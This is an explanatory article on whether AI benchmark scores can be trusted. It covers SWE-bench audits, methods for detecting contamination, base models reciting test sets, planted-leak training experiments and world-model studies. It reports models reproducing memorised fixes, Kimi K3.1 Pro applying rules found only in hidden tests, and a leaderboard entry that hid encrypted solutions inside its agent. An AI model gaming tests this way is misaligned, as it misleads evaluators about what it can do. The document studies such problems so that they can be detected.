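*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the figure of about 90% matched results from February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates had failed the exam the previous July, and they score well below the usual candidates. Martínez put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of a July sitting, at about the 62nd among first-time candidates, and at about the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned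 how the essays had been marked, which casts some doubt on the overall score of 298.

Weak human baselines are common. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with those of physicians on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22% of the physicians'. The gap may reflect what doctors write for strangers in their spare time more than how well they practice medicine. People also make the opposite mistake of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against.

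Even a correct percentile would not show how well GPT-4 could practise law. When a person passes a hard exam, we reasonably assume they have many other skills that usually go with passing, such as noticing that a client has left something out. In an interview discussed in the blog post *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that we cannot generalise this way about a machine, because its success at one sophisticated task does not indicate the same general competence. Most American states do not license people on the exam alone either, and also require a law degree and a review of the applicant's character.

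## Audits of benchmarks for faulty questions and leaked answers

Even if a benchmark tests the right ability, its scores can mislead if the answer key is wrong or the questions were in the model's training data. Auditors have checked several popular benchmarks for both problems. The most detailed account is of SWE-bench, a programming test that OpenAI helped make a standard and later stopped endorsing.

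### How SWE-bench tasks are built and marked

SWE-bench, built in 2023, takes its tasks from real bug fixes in twelve open-source projects written in the programming language Python and hosted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When users find a bug, they describe it in a post called an issue, and a programmer later submits a change that fixes it, called a pull request. For each task, the model gets the text of one issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

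A program marks the result with two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, so it shows whether a change has broken anything else. The model has no access to either set, and it passes the task only if its code passes every test. Nobody has to read the code to mark it. But programmers often wrote these tests to check one particular fix, after a long discussion with colleagues, so a different fix that works just as well can fail them.

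OpenAI tried to solve this in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. It kept 500 that seemed sound and called the set SWE-benchVerified. Launch announcements for new models came to regularly include the score. By February 2026, though, the highest score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

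OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not mention. One task is to change pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, so that it reads the labels that mark what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import get_annotation, a function the original programmer wrote, so a working solution fails if it has no function of that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the issue did not describe. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the tests check for three because the original fix dealt with all three. Another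 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited (59.4%), which is about 16% of the full 500. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, and models fail impossible tasks. The 16% is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. It also leaves out most tasks whose tests are lax enough to accept a wrong fix, since a model would rarely fail them.

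Even so, faults in 16% of the tasks were enough to make the benchmark a poor measure of the strongest models. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record. To score higher, a model would have to meet unstated requirements.

### Memorised fixes

A model that has seen the original fix can pass tests that require details missing from the issue. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had probably arrived around Django 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model could have learned about the parameter from Django's public release notes without training on SWE-bench.

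To search more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task's description, original fix and tests, and could vary its questions over 15 turns. Another model graded how much each reply revealed, and a further check looked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed the answer itself. OpenAI found that all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks.

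The published examples vary in strength. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned the fix with the correct line numbers, which is hard to explain unless it had trained on the benchmark or on a source that listed its tasks. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It produced the two lines of the original fix, which also cover a missing password, but a good programmer might have guessed most of the fix from the hint.

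Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix deletes these lines, so the model would have found them in the project during the test anyway, and GPT-5's question had already described the purpose of the change. Opus had clearly memorised some of Astropy's code, but this is weaker evidence that it had memorised the answer.

OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can subtract those tasks from the scores. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

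### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, also drawn from the history of code projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it withdrew the recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro that it had made five months earlier.

An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, software agents ran the tests and inspected the projects, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so there may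 be more broken tasks.

Some faults, such as overly strict tests and requirements missing from the instructions, had already appeared in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also found instructions that were misleading and tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

The best model scored 80.3%, but the agents judged 72.6% of the benchmark's tasks sound. Even if the model solved every sound task, 7.7 points of its score came from tasks judged broken (56 tasks). The engineers judged 65.9% of tasks sound, which raises the figure to 14.4 points (105 tasks). Both figures would be higher if the model failed any sound tasks.

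A broken task is easiest to pass when its tests check too little. The engineers chose this label more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents' review put the share at 4.1%, or about 30. Even if the best model passed all of these, it also passed another 36 tasks with a different main fault by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents'. In those tasks, the model must have satisfied a test that was too strict, or a requirement that the instructions omitted or contradicted. It may have followed the project's naming habits, guessed correctly or remembered the original fix.

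Some of these passes are correct solutions that happen to use the expected function name, so subtracting 8 to 14 points would not give the true score.

Memorisation seems to play a smaller part in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI probed models for SWE-Bench Pro fixes in February, it found rarer and milder leaks, and no model reproduced a whole fix word for word. But OpenAI and Anthropic knew of the risk. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites an April note beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score that mentioned evidence of memorisation, and a similar footnote from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could recompute old scores on the sound tasks alone.

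### Ways of looking for leaked questions

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test questions, usually by counting the word sequences a question shares with a document. Stock phrases cause false alarms, and so do documents that quote the same law or poem as the question.

In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) distinguish between exact copies of benchmark questions, reworded copies, and different questions from the same source, such as the other half of a question bank. A word search can reliably find only the exact copies, but in their training experiments reworded copies raised scores about as much as exact ones.

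Even a true match does not show that the model benefited. Ganhotra reports that Riddell, Ni and Cohan found in 2024 that models did much better on the programming problems in HumanEval and MBPP that most resembled the pretraining data than on the others. But common problems appear more often on the web and may also be easier.

An auditor who lacks the training data but can read the model's token probabilities can measure the model's loss on the test questions. Training lowers the loss on the text it uses, so test questions that were in the training data should have an unusually low loss. But plain or familiar wording also lowers the loss. Auditors try to correct for this by focusing on the least predictable tokens, or by comparing each question with slightly altered versions of it.

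Auditors also need a fair comparison between text the model has seen and text it has not. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, ran six trials in which the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. A classifier that used only the texts, without the language model, could separate them with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who found a difference in loss between those collections might have detected only a difference in style.

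The same researchers tested what kinds of leaks an audit based on loss can miss. They continued training a small model, Pythia-160m, on a mixture that included four copies each of 200 questions from the reading test SQuAD. They then compared its loss on these questions with its loss on 200 others, and subtracted the same difference in a matching model trained without the questions. On a scale set by that clean model, the gap was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled words. Training on the answers alone produced a gap of −0.01, so a model that had memorised an answer key might pass this kind of audit.

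People outside the companies that build models can often only send a model text and read its replies. To check whether a test question leaked into the training data, they can hide part of the question and ask the model to fill it in. But pretraining teaches models to predict missing text, so a good model will often succeed with questions it has never seen. The method also misses models that learned something from a question without storing its wording.

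Another approach is to let a model keep writing after it answers one question and check whether it produces other questions from the same test. A long, exact match is unlikely to be a guess if the input contained no part of the matching question. False alarms can still occur if the test contains pairs of nearly identical questions. The method probably misses many leaked questions, because a model can benefit from having seen a question it cannot recite, and developers train chat models to stop after answering.

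### Two estimates for the same questions

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used a word search and a gap-filling test to check 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, for contamination. The search suggested that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, and the gap-filling test suggested 72.5%.

For the lower figure, they entered the first 150 characters of each question into a web search engine. They flagged the question if the top five results contained the exact correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A flag indicates that the question is on the web, but doesn't show that any particular model trained on it. The search also misses pages ranked below the top five.

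For the higher figure, they tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in two ways. They hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was right, and asked it to fill in the hidden one, counting a hit if the reply shared at least half its words with the hidden text. They also hid the longest suitable word in the question and asked the model to supply it. They flagged any question with a hit on either task.

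The result depends heavily on what counts as a hit:

| Rule | Average over six models |
|---|---|
| Hidden wrong option reproduced exactly | 14.2% |
| At least half of the hidden option reproduced | 45.8% |
| Hidden word reproduced exactly | 47.4% |
| Half of the option, or the word | 72.5% |

Reddy and Karmakar compare the hidden-word result with a chance rate of about 0.002%, which assumes that words are picked from a dictionary at random. But anyone who has studied biology will complete "Which organelle produces most of a cell's energy through cellular ____?" with "respiration", whether or not they have seen the question before. A fair baseline would be the same models' success rate on new questions of the same kind.

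One model's results also suggest a fault in the marking. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%, but never reproduced a hidden option exactly or restored a single hidden word. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a distinctive kind of memorisation, but a marking program that failed to separate the model's answer from its reasoning could produce the same numbers.

They also estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores. They did not measure this gain directly, but calculated it by multiplying a reported accuracy of 0.74 by the share of questions flagged (13.8%) and a fixed factor of 0.4. Neither 13.8% nor 72.5% is a good estimate of the share of these questions that the six models trained on.

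### How much leakage an audit can detect

Audits are often wrong. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues in which only 201 of 335 audit outcomes were correct. An audit that detects nothing is particularly hard to interpret, because the benchmark may be clean or the audit may be too weak to find a problem.

Shihab and colleagues worked out what limits an audit's power when it relies on the model's behaviour. Let α be the share of the benchmark that the model saw in training, and m the number of items the auditor tests. Let ρ measure how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen items, with 0 for no difference. Whether anyone can detect the leak then depends on the product

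$$\alpha\,\rho\,\sqrt{m}$$

If this is close to 0, every possible test will catch a real leak hardly more often than it raises a false alarm.

In practice, an auditor uses a particular measurement, such as loss. Its strength, e, is the difference between its averages on seen and unseen items, divided by its standard deviation on unseen ones. It can never be larger than ρ. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a leak, the smallest share that the audit can detect is roughly

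$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

With e = 1, a leak has to cover 11% of a 500-item benchmark, or 19% of HumanEval's 164 problems, before the audit can be expected to find it. With e = 0.2, it has to cover 56% of a 500-item test, and detecting half that share would take four times as many items.

Even these figures are optimistic for small audits. Shihab and colleagues tested the formula in nine settings, where audits of the recommended size caught the leak between 1% and 74% of the time, instead of 80%. They did better when they first simulated the whole audit, using texts they knew the model had or had not seen. Outsiders seldom have such texts for a closed model, so they usually cannot say how large a leak they would have missed.

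The square-root rule applies when seen and unseen items give overlapping results. If a model does something it would practically never do without having seen the test, one instance can be enough evidence that it saw the test.

### Base models that recite their tests

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for leaked test questions in four base models that anyone can download: ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu), DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base (DeepSeek), Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) and MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, the usual way to test base models, but kept it from stopping after its answer. They then compared the rest of its output with the other questions in that test. They counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out all of it, including every option or passage and the correct answer,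 with no differences except in capitalization and spacing.

After solving one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in the test's order, with their official solutions. One of them kept the original's misspelling "examble". Overall, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (a school science test), 80.1% of the word problems in GSM8K, and 34.6% of GPQA-Main (graduate-level science questions).

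The order suggests that ERNIE trained on copies of the test files, not just on pages that quoted individual questions. Baidu may not have included the files in the training data on purpose, since they are public and a web crawler could have collected them.

The other models showed less contamination. MiMo reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval but less than 8% of every other test except WinoGrande. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and Tencent's 6.7%, and neither reproduced a complete question from OpenBookQA or GPQA-Main.

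Qin and colleagues do not treat matches on WinoGrande as evidence of a leak, although all four models appeared to reproduce between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark. Its questions come in pairs that differ in one word and have opposite answers. One pair describes Sarah as a better surgeon than Maria, and asks who always got the "easier" cases in one version and the "harder" cases in the other. A model that has one sentence in its input can write the other by changing a word, without having memorized it.

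Their strict rule also misses leaks. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's questions with more thorough tests, and its official solutions can differ from HumanEval's. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the questions in HumanEval+ but added the matching solution for only 6.1%, so the benchmark looks almost clean by the strict rule. Output length may also matter, because the models could write 4,096 tokens after each GPQA question but only 256 after each MMLU question, which left less room to recite other questions. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches does not show that the training data were clean.

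### Why zero credit is a pessimistic bound

Qin and colleagues estimated how much leaks might have raised the scores by recalculating them with every item flagged as leaked marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's fell from 80.01 to 75.03, Tencent's from 79.86 to 78.55 and DeepSeek's from 77.95 to 76.48. The flagged items include the WinoGrande false alarms, which account for about a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Tencent.

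Zero credit treats a model as if it would have failed every question it had memorised. This is surely too harsh. DeepSeek's model recited few HumanEval problems and still scored 76% on the test, so ERNIE could presumably have solved many of them without having seen them. Splitting each of ERNIE's scores into the items it recited and the rest gives a better picture:

| Benchmark | Share recited | Original score | Zero-credit score | Score on recited items | Score on the rest |
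|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86–87% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. ERNIE's zero-credit score on HumanEval is only 3.7%, although it solved all six of the problems it had not recited. The gap on GPQA-Main is much more informative. ERNIE answered 118 of the 155 recited questions correctly, but only 147 of the other 293 (50%). That rate is close to the other three models' scores on the whole test, 47.5% to 50.9%.

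If testers left out the recited items instead of marking them wrong, ERNIE's average would be about 84, still the highest, and MiMo and Tencent's model would each average about 80. These scores are too high because, as Chai and colleagues explain, a detector always misses some leaked items, which continue to raise the score. A model that can recite 96% of a file in order has probably seen the other 4% too. Removing items also changes the benchmark, so the new scores are not comparable with old ones.

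Giving leaked items zero credit has a similar weakness, because undetected leaks still earn marks. If Qin and colleagues count an item as leaked whenever the model reproduces the question, even without the options and answer, ERNIE's average falls further, to 60.93. The averages therefore don't show whether ERNIE is the best or the worst of the four models. Settling that would require questions that are in none of the models' training data.

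### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Test material can also get into a model during post-training. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported signs of this in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*. They studied Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of command-line work on which Moonshot reported a score of 65.7%. According to Qin and colleagues' summary of the report, the model stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions, in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

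Because K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, post-training is the likely source of the difference.

Qin and colleagues repeated part of the work with one attempt per task, using an automatic judge to spot the rules. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63, and K3 on 1. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

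A model may also know such a rule for more innocent reasons. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Its instructions give no pitch ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed the range that the hidden test checks for each of the four voices. It might have guessed them, since music textbooks give similar ranges. But K3 presumably has much the same textbook knowledge, so its six cases give a rough idea of how often guesses and errors by the judge occur.

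An agent may also find the answers during the test. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes an entry whose makers had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent software. To guard against such leaks during normal solving, Qin and colleagues excluded any rule that had appeared earlier in the output of the model's tools.

How K3.1 Pro learned the rules is unknown. It may have trained on the text of the tests. It may also have practised these tasks, or close copies, in reinforcement learning, where it could have learned the rules from rewards for passing without seeing them written down. The pattern fits the model's lower scores on MaxxBench, which alters familiar coding tasks.

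It is also unclear how much of the 65.7% depends on recalled rules. In one task, about radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro cited an instruction that the task did not contain and chose its formula to match, and its result fell within the range that the hidden test accepts. If K3.1 Pro passed all nine such tasks in normal solving only because of recall, recall would account for about 14 percentage points on those 63 tasks. The effect could be smaller, because K3.1 Pro might have passed some of them anyway, or larger, because a model can follow a rule without stating it.

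## Training experiments in which the data are known

Finding out how much of Kimi K3.1 Pro's score comes from hidden test rules would require training a second copy of the model on everything except the leaked material, which outsiders can't do. They can instead compare K3.1 Pro with other models, which differ from it in many other ways, or compare its results on leaked and unleaked questions, which may not be equally hard.

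Researchers who train their own models can avoid both problems. They can pick test questions at random, plant them in the training data and hold the rest back. Because chance alone decides which questions the model sees, the two groups should be equally hard on average, and the effect of the leak is

$$\text{effect} = \text{accuracy on planted questions} - \text{accuracy on held-back questions}$$

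Researchers can also train a model on data from an invented world whose rules they know completely, or remove something from ordinary text and see what the model learns without it. Pretraining is expensive, so most of these models have between tens of millions and a few billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

### A mathematics test planted in the training data

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Rylan Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights, on text from the FineWeb project. They mixed in between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models wrote out solutions, and a program checked the final answers. The first version of that program marked only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions correct,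 so the researchers helped its developers fix it.

Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test scored close to zero, about the same as models trained without it. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply towards the maximum. One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per weight, so 100 copies were a large share of the training text, about 2% for the largest model and a fifth for the smallest.

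The researchers then changed either the wording or the numbers in the problems, but not both. Either change eliminated the gain, and no model solved more than about 2 in 5,000 of the altered problems. The models had stored solutions to particular problems and learned no mathematics that they could apply to similar ones.

But the clean models could not solve these problems either. A model that already solves half of MATH might learn from thousands of worked solutions, as a student would, but these models were too weak to test that. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe how contamination and real reasoning ability would interact in larger models.

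The loss on the test responded much sooner than the scores. The researchers fitted a scaling law of the usual form,

$$L = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is the amount of computation used in training and E is the loss that would remain however much one used. For clean text they estimated E at 3.594. Almost every model that had trained on even a single copy of the test got below that, so by this reckoning one copy is worth more than unlimited computation on clean text. I would not put much weight on the extrapolation: a loss of 3.594 means giving the right token a typical probability of under 3%, and a model that can solve the problems must do far better.

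The safer finding is that a single copy leaves a measurable trace in the loss while adding nothing to the score.

Long memorised solutions are also harder to reproduce when tokens are sampled at random. At a sampling temperature of 0, a model always writes the most probable token, and at 1 it picks tokens according to their probabilities. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99% at temperature 1, it will reproduce a 100-token solution without error 37% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In the experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

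### How much of a leak survives further training

Developers keep training a model on fresh text after a leaked question has appeared in its training data, and this can undo much of the leak's effect. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted questions from seven benchmarks in training text between 4 and 144 times and held back 10,000 others. They tested models of up to 1.6 billion weights by checking which of the offered answers each model gave the highest probability, rather than having it write one.

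On multiple-choice tests, four copies of a question in the training data are enough to raise a model's score. A 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 52% on questions kept out of its training data and 68% on those it had seen four times. On MATH, ten copies did not raise scores. A small shift in probability can change which of a few short options a model picks, whereas a long solution requires it to get hundreds of tokens in a row right.

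The amount of other text matters just as much. A common guideline, named after a 2022 model called Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, but most recent models are trained on many times more. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the contamination experiment in a model of 1.5 billion weights trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the guideline. To save money, they ran nine other experiments in the same model, changing 1.8% of its training text in all, and found negligible interference between the experiments.

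| Model | Tokens per weight | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 20 | 6 points | 54 points |
| 774 million weights | 20 | 16 points | 47 points |
| 1.6 billion weights | 20 | 16 points | 43 points |
| 1.5 billion weights (*Train Once, Answer All*) | 140 | about 1 point | 19 points |

In the first three rows, larger models gain less from 144 copies only because they do better on the held-back questions and every model is close to the maximum on the planted ones.

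Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. If the step size is η and the decay rate λ, an early change to the weights has shrunk after n steps to the fraction

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^n$$

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that actual forgetting is even faster. They calculate from published settings that Meta's Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the start of its training by the end.

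They also tested forgetting directly in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Four exposures partway through training raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Leaks can still do harm. Models overfit most to questions that recur throughout training, which can happen when the questions are on long-lived web pages. Developers also tend to save their most test-like material for the end, when little training remains to dilute it. ERNIE can write out HumanEval in order, which shows that a current base model can retain large amounts of test material.

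A leak's effect on scores can also return after it has faded. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), a study of models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma3 families, found that pretraining on fresh text almost closed the score gap between contaminated and clean models, but that post-training then reopened it by up to 4 points, whether it used example answers or reinforcement learning. An audit of the base model alone could miss the returning effect.

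When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's separate practice problems, by contrast, test loss fell for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test but rose for models that had seen more. The same training improved predictions on renumbered problems in 14 of 17 conditions, so the heavily contaminated models apparently became slightly better at mathematics while losing their stored solutions. A lower test score after fine-tuning therefore does not always mean that a model has become worse at mathematics.

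Models can also generalize from planted material. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the training text with artificial school mathematics problems. The model became much better at new problems of this type, and slightly but measurably better at problems with more steps than any it had trained on. Another experiment on the same model complicates the search for leaks. The model completed 74.4% of a set of sequences word for word, although none had appeared verbatim in its training data.

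### Leaking answers that nobody could work out

When a model has seen a question in training and also has some ability to solve it, a right answer could come from memory or ability. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses tasks that ability alone cannot solve. Each of the 2,048 tasks describes a small database query or Python program with one value left open, and offers four values to choose from. A private list determines which is right, and the task gives no clue, so a model that has not trained on the list can only guess.

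Singh trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for two finished models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. He trained one adapter in each pair on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the remaining half. Each task therefore has a control, in which the same underlying model gets the same question but uses the adapter that was not trained on its answer.

| Model | Tasks | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Effect |
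|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 points |

This cleanly demonstrates that exposure raises scores, but we can infer little from it about how much a real leak would raise them. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, yet even the best adapter was right only about a third of the time. Singh also scaled the adapters down to between 28% and 44% and ran one of the four combinations at a very high temperature of 1.8. Different settings would presumably have given different effects.

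The gains persisted after rewording (3.2 to 10.3 points) and after a change to the names in the database or program (2.8 to 5.6 points). This differs from the collapse on reworded MATH problems because Singh's altered tasks keep the code that identifies each entry on the private list, so a model can still look up the answer. MATH problems have no such code, so rewording them removes the cue.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

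Planted tests can show that a model has memorised something, but an artificial world is more useful for studying what else it might have learned. Kenneth Li and colleagues used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The legal moves depend on the whole position.

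Researchers trained a small language model on transcripts of a board game. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which a player can move, and they did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. In the main version, the games consisted of random legal moves, so strategy played no part. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the model's chosen move was legal up to 99.99% of the time. When the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the tree of possible games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal on games drawn from the full tree, including the missing quarter, where a lookup table would have failed.

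The researchers also found that they could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a forum post about the experiment, explains how they checked that the model used this information. They altered the activity to match a slightly different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

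A follow-up, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), extended the test to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and again concluded that they learn the layout of the board.

### A map of Manhattan

A model that almost always makes legal moves may not be keeping track of the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of anything, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

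They therefore devised two stricter tests. The first checks that a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation. The second checks that, when two sequences lead to different situations, the model accepts some continuation after one that it rejects after the other, even if the difference only emerges many moves later.

The researchers applied these tests to models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. The training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random wandering.

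| Training routes | Same situation: agreement on continuations | Different situations: differences detected | Valid routes after forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 100% |

All three models proposed a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. The last column gives results when the researchers replaced a tenth of the turns with the legal turn that the model rated lowest. The model that was best at finding short routes then performed very badly, while the one trained on random routes still performed well. The random-route model also began to fail when detours became very frequent, and 51% of its routes were valid when three-quarters of the turns were forced.

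Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct directions with the same rate of random errors was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model had not recovered the map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the activity to correspond to a different intersection, the model usually continued as if the taxi were there. The network contained a map, but the model sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on long trips.

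The model sometimes proposes illegal turns because it packs thousands of intersections into overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can take over, and the model proposes a turn that is legal there but not at the current one. The test made this more likely because its destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. Artificially strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

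However, this changes the conclusion only for the random-route model. For the two models trained on efficient routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify just 13% and 17% of intersections to the same standard, which supports the original conclusion. A driver who always takes the shortest route seldom needs to know the surrounding streets, and the training data did little to make these models learn them.

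Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A model trained on random games passed their stricter tests and kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves, but a model trained on championship games, which cover only a small part of what can happen in Othello, failed at both.

Making the model larger does not necessarily help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that adding layers substantially improved results on the taxi task, while widening them made hardly any difference. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a narrow model with 88 million weights stayed on the map in 96.7% of rides, a higher share than the original model with 1.5 billion weights.

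### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can know where it is and still lack the law that governs what happens next. In a later paper, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses, but Isaac Newton's law explains them and applies to much else:

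$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

To find out which the model resembled, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A few examples should have been enough if it had been using something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit these predictions found a different, meaningless law for each sample of solar systems, such as one in which the force depends only on the cosine of the cosine of one mass. The same procedure recovered the right law from a model that had received the true masses and relative positions and velocities.

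They ran a similar test on Othello models by training them on new questions about the board. The models often treated two boards as alike if both allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were in different places. When asked to reconstruct a position, they frequently got the discs wrong but the legal moves right. The earlier finding that a network contains the position still stands, but the model may not use that information for a new task.

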